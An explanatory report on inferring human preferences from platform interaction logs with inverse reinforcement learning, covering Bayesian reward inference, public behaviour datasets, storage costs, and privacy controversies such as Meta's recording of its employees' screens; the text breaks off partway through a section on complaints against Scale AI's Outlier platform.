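# Learning human preferences from platform interaction logs: promise, data requirements and limits

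## The proposal to learn preferences from platform logs

Online platforms record which posts their users click, how far they scroll, what they watch and what they buy. A company can use such an interaction log to guess what a user will do next. A more ambitious use is to infer what the user wants. The usual tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. A reward function describes numerically how much the person values each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward.

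In a 2017 essay, the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans proposed applying IRL to platform logs. Most of the essay is a warning about how IRL goes wrong, and the proposal takes up only a few lines. They wrote that part of the method's appeal is that the data needs no special preparation. Any record of people doing things might serve, and they mentioned history books, YouTube videos and the trillions of data points in Facebook's logs.

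Books and videos are hard to use, though. An IRL algorithm takes as input a list of pairs, each made up of a situation and what the person did in it, and a film is not divided up that way. Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of footage of two co-pilots flying a plane. The frames show only a little of what is going on, the recording jumps forward in time, and some of the actions are as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod. Someone also has to decide what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values. Any program that labels actions automatically has to assume an answer, and more footage cannot correct a wrong assumption, because film does not record the mental process behind the blow.

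A platform largely avoids this problem. It can store the HTML (the code from which a browser draws a page) or the pixels that the user saw, along with each click and scroll. The situation and the action are therefore recorded separately, and the same is true of anything else people do on a computer. Steinhardt and Evans conceded that many people have little ability to use a computer, and that preferences about physical activities seem hard to learn from computer use.

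### Why researchers wanted such data

Much of the interest in IRL as a safety method came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI research studies how to achieve objectives but has little to offer on how to choose them, so a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. He proposed giving the machine no fixed objective of its own beyond realising human values, leaving it uncertain about what those values are, and letting it learn about them from people's choices. In the slides for his talk *AI: The Story So Far*, he went further and called human behaviour the best source of information about human values.

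Russell often uses the example of a household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind coffee beans and make coffee with steamed milk. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning. The example also appears in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

In that interview, Russell pointed to books, films and the web as sources of evidence, since they record "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". In a short essay for the website Edge, he called it crucial that such sources also record people's attitudes to what others do. He was therefore relying largely on the written and filmed material that Steinhardt and Evans considered hard to use. Platform logs are easier to use, but they record a great many actions and, apart from comments and reactions, few judgments of those actions. Learning from logs also makes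 the machine a passive observer, which Russell thought second best. People scrolling through a feed are not trying to teach the machine, whereas an owner who wants a robot to be useful would explain things and point out where the spare coffee is.

The other attraction of using logs is that it could save money. The obvious alternative is to ask people what they prefer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person compares two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system learns a reward function from many such choices. Developers of language models adopted this approach on a large scale, but it is expensive. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a smaller contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered in weekly batches over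 six weeks and much of the early batches unusable.

Asking ordinary users costs less but yields little feedback. Only 1–3% of chatbot users ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Chang, Gomez and colleagues therefore recorded paid workers' mouse movements and, through webcams, their gaze as they read answers from language models. Models given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%. The gain is modest and the sample was small, but the added data came from behaviour the workers produced anyway.

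### One user and one feed

The vocabulary of IRL is easiest to learn from one example. Suppose Mina opens a social feed on her phone while waiting for a bus.

The *state* is the situation in which Mina acts. It includes the posts on the screen and anything else that affects her choice, such as her bus arriving or a friend having already told her the news in the top post. An *action* is what she does in that state, such as clicking, scrolling, typing a query or closing the app. The log captures only part of the state, perhaps the page's HTML or a screenshot, and that part is the *observation*. Steinhardt and Evans called the stored page the state, which is fair shorthand as long as nothing off the screen affects her choice.

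The *transition function* is the rule that says which state follows a given state and action. If Mina clicks on a recipe, the recipe opens; if she scrolls, new posts slide up. The rule can involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each possible next state. Here a platform is in an unusually good position, since its own software produces much of what comes next, while a researcher working from old video footage has to guess. (The bus remains outside its control.)

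Mina's *policy* is the rule by which she picks actions in each state. It may also be random, so that she opens, say, a third of the recipes that come up and ignores the rest. Her *reward function* might assign 2 to reading a recipe and −1 to a quarrel in the comments. Nobody observes those numbers, not even Mina. IRL is the attempt to infer them from observed states and actions.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) quotes Russell's 1998 definition of the problem, which has three inputs: measurements of a person's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the person's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. A platform can match these closely if the company keeps all the necessary data and code. Clicks and scrolls record behaviour, stored screens stand in for sensory inputs, and the platform's own code is a partial model of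 the environment.

### From clicks to a reward function

More than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir therefore proposed to give every candidate a probability and to update those probabilities as actions come in. Write R for a candidate reward function, s₁, s₂, … for the states and a₁, a₂, … for the actions that Mina took in them. Bayes' theorem then gives

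P(R | all states and actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of R given the log. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before the log is considered. Each remaining factor is the probability that a person with reward function R would have done what Mina did at that step. The log therefore shifts probability toward reward functions that make her actions likely.

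The formula is empty until someone fills in those factors, and doing so requires a behavioural model: an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. The common choice is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over every available action b

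Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. It is the immediate reward plus the rewards that can follow, with later ones discounted, so it depends on the transition function. For example, the value of opening a recipe depends on what opening it leads to. The parameter β controls how noisy the person's choices are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choices are completely random when β = 0, and that as β grows towards infinity the person always takes the best option.

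*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers one derivation of the exponential form. The derivation assumes only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available. The maximum-entropy distribution that fits this description, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond it, is the Boltzmann form, and a wider margin means a smaller β. Random-utility models, which are widely used in marketing research, instead add random noise to each option's value and assume the person picks the highest result. The two models coincide only for one particular noise distribution. The Boltzmann form remains the default, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on the same choice model and the same posterior.

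Now the smallest possible example. The feed shows Mina posts A and B together 100 times. Each time she clicks one of them, and 73 times it is A. Nothing of interest follows a click, so Q is simply the value of the post. Set β = 1. The model then fixes the odds of a click on A:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(value of A − value of B)

The observed odds are 73 to 27, so the best estimate of the difference in value is ln(73/27), about 1.0. This calculation uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns pairwise comparisons into scores. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, calls that model the backbone of reward modelling for language models.

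The Bayesian version also shows how strong the evidence is. If A and B were worth the same to Mina, every click would have probability 0.5. If A were worth 1 more, each click on A would have probability 0.73 and each click on B 0.27. Multiplying the probabilities of all 100 clicks under each hypothesis shows that Mina's clicks are about 59,000 times more probable if A is worth 1 more than if the values are equal. An analyst who initially thought equal values were 1,000 times more likely than a difference of 1 would then favour the difference by about 59 to 1. With a prior that favours no particular difference, there is about a 95% posterior probability that the difference lies between 0.55 and 1.44.

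Reading the count of 73 to 27 as a precise measurement of a preference depends on several assumptions. The count would be the same even if one of them were false.

A click counts as a comparison only if Mina saw both posts. A log can establish exposure, meaning that an item was on display, but she may not have noticed it. Suppose that on 40 of the 100 occasions, B was at the bottom edge of the screen and she clicked A because it was the only post she saw. That leaves 60 real comparisons, of which A won 33 and B won 27, and the estimated difference drops from 1.0 to 0.2.

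The click must also be a deliberate choice between these two posts. Some clicks are accidental. More importantly, a real user can scroll past both posts or put the phone away, which makes the set of options larger than the formula assumes. Jeon and colleagues describe a general risk that when the options are implicit, the analyst may get them wrong and so infer a worse reward function. A missing click is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point for chatbots, where a user who leaves no feedback on an answer may still have liked it, and where some answers draw feedback more readily than others.

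Mina also had limited information when she clicked. She had seen the headline and picture but had not read the post, so if the headline oversold it, the 73 clicks measure the headline's appeal. Steinhardt and Evans give a simpler example, in which someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

The value β = 1 was also an assumption. With β = 2 the same clicks imply a difference of 0.5, and with β = 0.5 they imply 2.0, because the clicks determine only the product of β and the difference. Estimating β from other behaviour helps up to a point, but noise is a poor model of systematic habits such as putting off work one cares about. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting β first led to better decisions overall than assuming it equals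 1, but that a well-tuned β could not always make up for systematic biases such as caring too much about immediate reward.

Finally, multiplying 100 factors together treats the hundredth showing of a post like the first. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person's policy does not change over time or in response to what has happened so far. Russell remarks that smelling a rose is rewarding, but not 100 times in a row, and the same is presumably true of seeing a post.

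### Predicting, imitating and learning what someone wants

A log like Mina's can serve three aims, which are easy to confuse because all three may start from the same model of which action follows which screen.

Predicting what Mina will do next is enough to rank a feed by expected clicks, and it does not require a reward function. Imitating her means acting as she would, for instance by sorting her messages the way she does. Learning what she wants means recovering her reward function, so that a system can help her in situations where it has nothing to predict from or copy.

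Ramachandran and Amir make a related distinction between reward learning and apprenticeship learning, in which a machine uses an expert's actions to decide on its own. They argue for learning the reward function first because it carries over when the environment changes. If the platform replaced its feed with a search box, a record of how Mina scrolls would lose most of its use, but knowing that she likes recipes would still help. Reward learning also differs from imitation. In Russell's example, a robot that copied its owner would drink the coffee rather than bring it, as the owner wants.

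Steinhardt and Evans spend more effort on a less obvious problem, which is that a model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about preferences. Someone might do a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. The correct model can be at most one percentage point more accurate, and a small error elsewhere in it could cancel that advantage. But the first model fails completely if the person gets the chance to take a shortcut to the goal. Accurate prediction of the next click is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured what the user wants.

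Testing in more varied situations would catch that mistake, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that it would not catch all of them. Their other example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse whatever he does. The claim that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of circumstances but may still be false. They conclude that predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value. They add that if people choose more in line with their values when they take time, consult experts or try the options first, then predicting those considered choices would be enough. Most decisions on a feed take a second or two, so few of them are probably of this kind.

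## What has to be recorded: screens, actions and time

Companies already log behaviour on an enormous scale, but most of these logs contain very little of what the user saw. A typical row has a user ID, an item ID, the type of action and some indication of when it happened. That is enough for a recommendation system, which can learn that people who watch one video tend to watch another without any information about what either looks like. IRL needs more, because the Boltzmann formula includes a state and a sum over every action the person could have taken at that moment, and an item ID provides neither.

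### Billions of rows without a screen

Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) released *VK-LSVD*, which they describe as the largest public industrial dataset of short-video viewing. It comes from the Russian social network VK and has 40.8 billion rows, covering 10 million users and almost 20 million videos over six months. Each row records one showing of a video to a user, including the number of seconds watched, whether the video appeared in the feed or in search, and whether the user liked, disliked, shared or bookmarked it, opened its comments or clicked on its author. Users liked the video in 2.9% of showings and disliked it in 0.03%, so nearly all the evidence about preferences is watch time.

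The dataset replaces each video with 64 numbers that VK's own models computed from its content. The rows are in chronological order but have no timestamps, and each pair of user and video appears only once. If someone watches a clip on Monday and again on Friday, the Friday viewing time is added to the Monday row. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether someone came back to a clip or left it looping unattended.

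Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Yambda-5B*, published a similar log from Yandex's music service, with 4.79 billion events from 1 million users over 11 months. It does have timestamps, rounded to five seconds, and it gives the percentage of each track that the person played. A further field marks whether the listener found the track alone or the service recommended it, which was the case for 49% of listens. A track that was on the screen and that nobody played has no row. (T-ECD, a 2025 shopping dataset, is larger than either of these at 135 billion interactions, but Poslavsky and colleagues note that it is synthetic, so it is no evidence of what any real person wants.)

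None of the twelve earlier datasets of online behaviour compared in *OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) records both real users' actions and the pages they saw. Eight took their actions from real users, including one with 571 million Amazon reviews and one with 100 million actions on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, but did not store the pages. The other four stored what was on the screen, but their actions came from annotators, videos or language models. Annotators' actions don't show their own preferences, since someone paid to book a flight on a test site may have no wish to fly.

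### Shopping logs that keep the page

Wang and colleagues built the OPeRA dataset to fill this gap, and it is probably the closest public match to the record that Steinhardt and Evans described. They recruited 84 Amazon customers in the United States and asked them to install a browser plugin and shop as usual for four weeks. Of these, 51 contributed at least one shopping session.

The plugin logged clicks, scrolls and typed text on Amazon's pages, along with page loads and switches between tabs. With each action it stored the time, the page's HTML and a screenshot. The log also identifies the button or link clicked and the start and end positions of each scroll. The stored HTML marks which clickable elements were in view, which matters because a page usually extends well below the visible screen. With a probability of 8%, a pop-up asked the shopper to explain an action, such as using a filter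 or returning to a tab. The plugin collected 692 sessions, 28,904 pairs of action and observation, and 604 explanations, or one for about every 48 actions.

Scrolls make up 66.5% of those actions and clicks about 18%. But Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a filtered version with no scrolls, which has 527 sessions and 5,856 actions. They also removed tab switches, page navigation and clicks on blank parts of the page, and discarded sessions with fewer than five actions as uninformative. They dropped scrolls because text-based language models might handle continuous movements poorly. This removes a lot of information about preferences, because scrolling past a product is the most common way to turn it down.

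Some events in a log are inferred rather than recorded directly. To protect privacy, the plugin did not record checkout details, so Wang and colleagues counted a purchase whenever someone clicked a button such as "buy now" or "proceed to checkout". Their count therefore includes shoppers who backed out after seeing the delivery charge. The payment scheme may also have influenced some purchases, because participants earned $5 for each week in which they completed a purchase session and explained at least two actions, plus a $10 bonus for four such weeks in a row.

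SHOPCART is larger and simpler. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, built it from Amazon's traffic logs. It contains 31,865 sessions and 230,965 actions from 3,526 people who had opted into a test feature and agreed to data collection. Each page is recorded as simplified HTML. Only three kinds of action are included: clicking, typing something and submitting it, and ending the session, so scrolls are again missing. About 86% of the sessions ended without a purchase.

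A later paper, *Shop-R1* (2025), gives SHOPCART's size as about 52,000 sessions. This is probably not an error, because the paper's training and test examples include 44,883 session endings, more than the total number of sessions Lu and colleagues reported. The two papers evidently used different versions of the dataset, so their results are not directly comparable.

The newest and largest of these datasets, from *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), contains 577,670 actions by 11,010 users in 64,729 sessions on one of Asia's biggest shopping platforms. It includes scrolls, and scrolling down the feed alone accounts for 38% of the actions. The images in the dataset are renderings of feeds and product pages that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt from the logged sessions and items, not captures of users' screens.

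### Recording the whole device

These three datasets only record activity within one shop. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) introduces NAPsack, a tool that records whatever is on the screen, whichever program the person is using.

NAPsack takes screenshots continuously and can also log clicks, mouse movements, scrolls and key presses. It groups neighbouring events of the same kind into bursts and keeps only the screenshots from just before each burst begins and just after it ends. A vision-language model then processes these screenshots in batches of 60 and writes a short description of each action, such as clicking the "Downloads" folder in a sidebar.

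To test this, one of the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions of ordinary computer use, and two of the researchers prepared 354 reference descriptions of what happened. A language model then scored how closely NAPsack's descriptions matched the references, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.48 when the labelling model received a whole session at once and 0.57 when the session was split into batches. Keeping only the frames around input events gave 0.60 and cut storage from 295 MB to 76 MB. Adding the input events themselves raised the score to 0.70. Each score has a margin of about 0.03, so discarding three quarters of the data did not measurably lower the score, while adding input events clearly raised it. Human raters also preferred the version with input events, which won 86% of its comparisons, against 50% for the same version without them. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the difference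 to short keyboard actions, such as a single command or a switch between windows, which are easy to miss in pictures.

The test was small and covered one person's desktop. The researchers also made the reference descriptions by correcting the best of NAPsack's own outputs by hand, which may have favoured whichever version supplied most of them.

Shaikh and colleagues then applied the tool to existing phone recordings from a project called Screenomics. They chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day, and took 28 days of data from March and April 2021. This gave 1.9 million screenshots, 1,837 hours of screen time and 359,219 labelled actions. Screenomics did not capture taps or typing, so the tool had to label actions from screenshots alone, the condition that scored 0.60 in the desktop test. The lack of input records is a milder form of the difficulty that Steinhardt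 and Evans saw in film. It also meant the researchers could not use input events to choose frames, so they removed near-duplicates. Their software reduced each screenshot to a 256-bit fingerprint and discarded the screenshot if its fingerprint differed from the previous one by 5 bits or fewer. This could miss a small change, such as a heart icon turning red.

### What a year of screens would take up

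Shaikh and colleagues do not specify whether the 76 MB figure covers one ten-minute session or all three. Storing such records for an hour of use would take an estimated 456 MB if the figure covers one session, or 152 MB if it covers all three.

The phone recordings total 1,837 hours for 20 people over 28 days. That is about 92 hours each, which suggests allowing for about 1,200 hours per person per year.

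| | If 76 MB covers 30 minutes | If 76 MB covers 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of use | 76 × 2 = 152 MB | 76 × 6 = 456 MB |
| One user for a year | 1,200 × 152 MB ≈ 182 GB | 1,200 × 456 MB ≈ 547 GB |
| One million users for a year | 182 petabytes | 547 petabytes |
| The same million with every frame kept (295 MB) | 708 petabytes | 2,124 petabytes |

These estimates are rough, partly because the file sizes come from a desktop screen and the hours come from phones. Shaikh and colleagues also give average daily use as 4 hours 32 minutes, but their own total works out at about 3 hours 17 minutes a day. Using the higher figure would raise every yearly estimate by 38%. The estimates also cover the whole device. A platform that recorded only its own pages, for users who spent an hour a day there, would need 55 to 166 GB per user-year.

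Ordinary logs are much smaller than screen recordings. *Recurrent Preference Memory for Efficient Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video log of more than 500 billion interactions by about 500 million users over 47 days. The log takes up about 200 terabytes, or roughly 400 bytes per interaction and 3 MB per user-year. Storing an hour of screens a day would take about 20,000 to 50,000 times as much space per user. Recording everybody this way looks impractical, but recording a sample looks feasible. A year of screens from 1,000 users would take 55 to 166 terabytes, less than that one existing log.

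### Pixels, HTML or a replayable page

A screenshot is the most faithful record of what was on the screen, including the layout, the pictures and any notification covering a post. But screenshots take up a lot of storage, and software has to identify what the pixels show.

HTML is easier to work with because the text, links and buttons are already labelled. But a page's code differs from what a person sees. Lu and colleagues removed scripts from SHOPCART's pages because shoppers never see them and they might mislead a language model. They also removed styling and purely visual elements, which may have included the reason for a click, such as a bright discount badge. OPeRA simplifies pages using rules written for each common type of page, and anything the rules do not select is lost. Stored HTML also usually links to images on a server rather than containing them, so a page saved today may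 be missing images in two years.

The third option is to store the parts of the page and rebuild it when needed. The platform would log which items it displayed, in what order, on what size of screen and with which version of its software, and would keep one copy of each item. This takes little storage, since a list of 50 items at 8 bytes each is 400 bytes, about as much as a single interaction in the short-video log. UserArena demonstrates the approach for feeds and product pages. A researcher using a rebuilt page can also open a product that the real shopper never clicked, which isn't possible with a folder of screenshots.

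A platform can rebuild a page accurately only if it has kept everything the page was made from, including old prices, deleted posts, earlier versions of edited headlines and retired code. Even then, the rebuilt page shows what the user should have seen, which may differ from what appeared on a phone with a slow connection and extra-large type. The platform could check for such differences by keeping real screenshots from a small random sample of visits.

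### From raw events to actions

Devices report events much finer than what a person would call an action. One flick of the thumb can produce dozens of scroll events, so whoever processes the log has to decide where an action begins and ends. NAPsack does this with time limits. Two clicks belong to the same burst if they are no more than 0.2 seconds apart, and two key presses if they are no more than 0.5 seconds apart. A burst of scrolling can last at most 3 seconds and a burst of typing at most 6. Shaikh and colleagues chose these limits by judgement and advise setting them again for each new interface. Page views can also be duplicated. *SIGIR 2021 E-Commerce Workshop Data Challenge* (2021), which describes a log of nearly 5 million shopping sessions, warns that opening one product page may create two rows.

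These details matter because Bayesian IRL multiplies the probabilities of all the actions together. Suppose Mina is 1.5 times as likely to flick past a post if she dislikes the topic as she is if she doesn't. If the log splits a single flick into ten events and the analyst treats each as a separate choice, the evidence that she dislikes the topic becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, when it should be 1.5 to 1.

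Leaving actions out distorts the result in a different way. Mina clicked post A 73 times and post B 27 times. Suppose the feed had also shown her the pair another 300 times, and she had scrolled past both. If the value of scrolling on is set to 0 and β to 1, post A has a value of ln(73/300), about −1.4, and post B has a value of ln(27/300), about −2.4. The difference is still 1.0, as it was without the scrolls, but the scrolls also show that she usually preferred to move on. Without them, as in SHOPCART or the filtered version of OPeRA, there is no way to tell a feed she likes from one she mostly ignores.

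Doing nothing can also be a choice, as when a person lets a video play to the end and the next one start without touching the screen. A tool that saves frames only around input events would miss this, whereas VK's log captures it as watch time. A log for preference learning therefore needs an entry whenever the user acts or the content changes.

Longer stretches of behaviour also need boundaries. Wang and colleagues started a new session after any pause longer than 78 minutes, because 99% of the pauses in their first week of data were shorter. They also ended a session whenever someone clicked to buy an item or add it to the cart. If someone shopping for a camping trip added a tent to the cart and then looked for a sleeping bag, the two actions would therefore fall in separate sessions.

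### The list on display

Researchers who study recommendation systems call the items on a user's screen *impressions*. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), a review of methods that use impressions, calls them a novel data source, although any model of choice needs them. On a feed, the options in the Boltzmann sum are mostly the posts on display, so a log that contains only the post Mina clicked is not enough to calculate how likely the click was.

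Public data of this kind has been scarce. *ContentWise Impressions* (2020) reports that most industrial datasets with impressions either stayed private or came out during competitions under terms that forbade redistribution. VK's log is an improvement because it has a row for every video the service showed, including those people skipped.

A complete log would also record each item's position, because people tend to click what is near the top, and which items appeared on screen. The server can record that it sent Mina 20 posts, but only her phone can record that she stopped scrolling after four. An analyst who assumes she considered all 20 will count 16 rejections that never happened. Scroll positions and screen size are enough to correct this error, and OPeRA's marks for elements in view serve the same purpose.

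Some logs also include items that the platform considered but did not show. Poslavsky and colleagues list one such dataset, RecFlow, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Mina could not have clicked on items she was not shown, so they do not belong in the sum, but they are useful for working out what the feed could have shown her next.

### A feed whose rules change

IRL normally takes the transition function as given. Steinhardt and Evans use the example of someone parking a car, where a simulator can supply it. A platform's transition function keeps changing, although the platform's own code seems an even better source than a simulator. Engineers retrain the ranking system, new posts arrive, and the system continually updates its model of each user. Ploshkin and colleagues put the delay for the user-model updates at tens of seconds in live systems. The same click on the same screen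 can therefore lead to different feeds on different days.

Ignoring changes to the ranking system leads to wrong estimates. Suppose opening a recipe leads to more recipes 80% of the time under one version and 20% of the time under the next. An analyst who pools equal amounts of data from the two versions will estimate 50%, which is wrong for both. If Mina opens recipes partly to get more of them, the estimate of how much she likes recipes will also be wrong.

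The most exact remedy is to log the version of the ranking system, the items it chose from, the scores it gave them and any random numbers it used. The platform could then rerun the decision or work out what would have followed a different click, but it would have to keep every old version working. An easier method is to estimate the transition function separately for each version, but a version that runs for only a few days will leave little data on rare actions. Showing some items at random helps with this. KuaiRand, another Kuaishou dataset that Poslavsky and colleagues list, includes videos that the platform showed at random, so the ranking system's predictions about the user did not determine what came next.

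Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem in UserArena by rendering the feed in advance. A simulated shopper scrolls through it, and clicking on a product opens its page without changing the items further down. This makes experiments repeatable, but it leaves out one of the main effects of a click on a real platform, which is to change what the feed shows next.

Mina's choices depend on what she expects the platform to do, which even a perfect copy of the ranking system would not show. If she believes that one click on celebrity gossip will fill her feed with it for a week, she may skip a story she would enjoy. An analyst who assumes she knows that a single click has almost no effect will conclude that she dislikes gossip.

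### Long records of the same people

Much of what people want takes weeks or years to get, so a record has to cover enough time for a plan to become visible. Steinhardt and Evans borrow a distinction from econometrics between *panel data*, which follows the same people over time, and *repeated cross-section data*, which has a snapshot of different people at each date. They expected internet services to have far more short snapshots than long histories.

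Snapshots don't show whether the same people are acting each time. Suppose that 10% of a shop's visitors look at running shoes on any given evening. These could be the same enthusiasts every evening, or every visitor could have an independent 10% chance of looking each evening. The snapshots would be identical, however many evenings the shop recorded. Following the same people for two evenings would separate the explanations, because 10% would look on both evenings in the first case and 1% in the second. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point with opinion polls, where a 2-point rise for a candidate could mean that 2% of voters switched to that candidate, or that 6% switched to the candidate and 4% switched away.

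Plans make it harder to infer preferences from short records. For example, on the same evening one person might read about visas, another compare flights and a third buy a suitcase. They may have different interests, or they may all be planning a trip but be at different stages. Knowing their ages and where they live narrows the possibilities, but Steinhardt and Evans doubt that such information is enough in general. According to an editorial note on their essay, short records would not matter if one knew a person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every possible state. A log only shows what the person did in the states they reached.

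Existing datasets tend to offer either long histories or screens:

| Dataset | Source | People | Average record per person | What it keeps of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VK-LSVD | Poslavsky and colleagues | 10 million | about 4,080 videos shown, over six months | item number and 64 content values |
| Yambda-5B | Ploshkin and colleagues | 1 million | about 4,790 events, over 11 months | item number and content values for most tracks |
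| SHOPCART | Lu and colleagues | 3,526 | 66 actions in 9 sessions | simplified HTML |
| UserArena | Zhao and colleagues | 11,010 | 52 actions in 6 sessions | rebuilt pages |
| OPeRA (full) | Wang and colleagues | 51 | 567 actions in 14 sessions, within four weeks | HTML and screenshots |
| Phone recordings | Shaikh and colleagues | 20 | about 18,000 labelled actions, over 28 days | screenshots |

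The phone recordings come closest to having both, but they cover only 20 people and don't include their taps. UserArena also has a subset of 5,768 users whose visits Zhao and colleagues linked in order, averaging 10 sessions and 86 actions per user. In 58% of consecutive pairs of sessions, the shopper returned to a product category from the previous visit. This suggests that many searches continue across visits and that a dataset of unconnected sessions would break them up.

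Long records are biased towards people who stay. Ploshkin and colleagues included only listeners who had been active during the first ten months and again afterwards. This excludes anyone who tried the service, disliked it and left, although leaving is one of the clearest signs of preference a platform can observe.

### What happens away from the screen

Companies such as Facebook and Google hold long histories of individual users. Steinhardt and Evans point out that these are systematically incomplete because they cover only what people do online. They give the example of a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. The log would probably contain all of that reading, but it is much less likely to contain the final exam, the pass mark and the internship that followed. Emails might reveal some of these events, but the reading would still be heavily over-represented.

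The shopping data has smaller gaps of the same kind. OPeRA's plugin worked only on Amazon in the Chrome browser. Nearly 7% of the logged actions are returns to a tab, and the log does not show what the shopper did while away. They might have been comparing prices in another shop. The log also omits what happens after delivery, such as whether the shoes fit. Shaikh and colleagues recorded everything on their participants' phones and still called the screen a narrow proxy for a person's wider situation.

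This gap is more harmful than random data loss because, for many activities, the effort happens online and the reward comes later and elsewhere. A method that uses only records of the effort may wrongly infer that the person enjoys it, as in the example of the 99 days of boring work. In the student's case, another year of the same logging would add more course notes but still not include the exam.

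## Privacy, consent and law when whole screens are recorded

Preference learning needs the state as well as the action. OPeRA and NAPsack captured the state by saving web pages or screenshots. A stored screen is far more intrusive than a stored click. If Mina opens a chat on her phone, a click log gains one row with her user number, the chat's number and the time. A screenshot from the same moment shows her sister's name, photograph and new message about a biopsy, and perhaps a banner from the bank with a login code.

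Mina may have agreed to the recording, but her sister hasn't and probably doesn't know about it. The same is true of everyone else whose posts, emails or pictures appear on Mina's screen. A tool that logs key presses also stores any password she types, even when the screen shows only dots.

It is hard to remove the intrusive part of a recording and keep the useful part. If Mina reads the message, closes the app and rings her sister, the message explains what she did. An analyst who sees only that she left after nine seconds may conclude that the app bored her.

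### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their work computers. The tool, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta wanted to build AI agents that could do office tasks and argued that its models needed real examples of people using computers, according to LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). This is closer to imitation than to reward learning, since the aim was to teach computer use rather than to learn anyone's values. But learning preferences this way would use the same raw material, a screen paired with what the person did next, so a company that tried it could expect similar trouble.

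In late May the Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported from internal documents that MCI covered more than 200 apps and websites. MCI produced so much data that some employees used up a month's home internet allowance within days. Meta acknowledged to staff that the tool would capture any email or direct message sent to a US employee, wherever the sender was. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold said the company had installed MCI only on US employees' devices and that the focus was on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. Even if that is the purpose, the recordings still contain the messages.

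One employee analysed MCI's log files and found that they also contained the addresses of visited web pages and whatever people had copied to the clipboard, stored unencrypted. She thought anyone with that much data could produce "a complete behavioral model" of office work. Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

Meta employees could not at first opt out of the company's tracking tool. They feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and more than 1,500 had signed a petition by early June (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). Meta then let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and let some request exemptions (Bloomberg, *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool*, 2026). The petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

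On 22 June an engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside Meta could open the databases holding the recordings. The exposed material included private conversations and performance data, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. One employee pointed out that thousands of staff had viewed their own tax and medical information on their work computers. Meta announced a pause in the tracking program the same day and said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

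The programme was still suspended in mid-September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it had not cancelled the programme and indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. The company had not disclosed whether it had trained a model on the recordings.

### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale runs Outlier, where freelancers write prompts and rank AI models' answers. The rankings are the comparison data from which reward models learn. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* and Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026).

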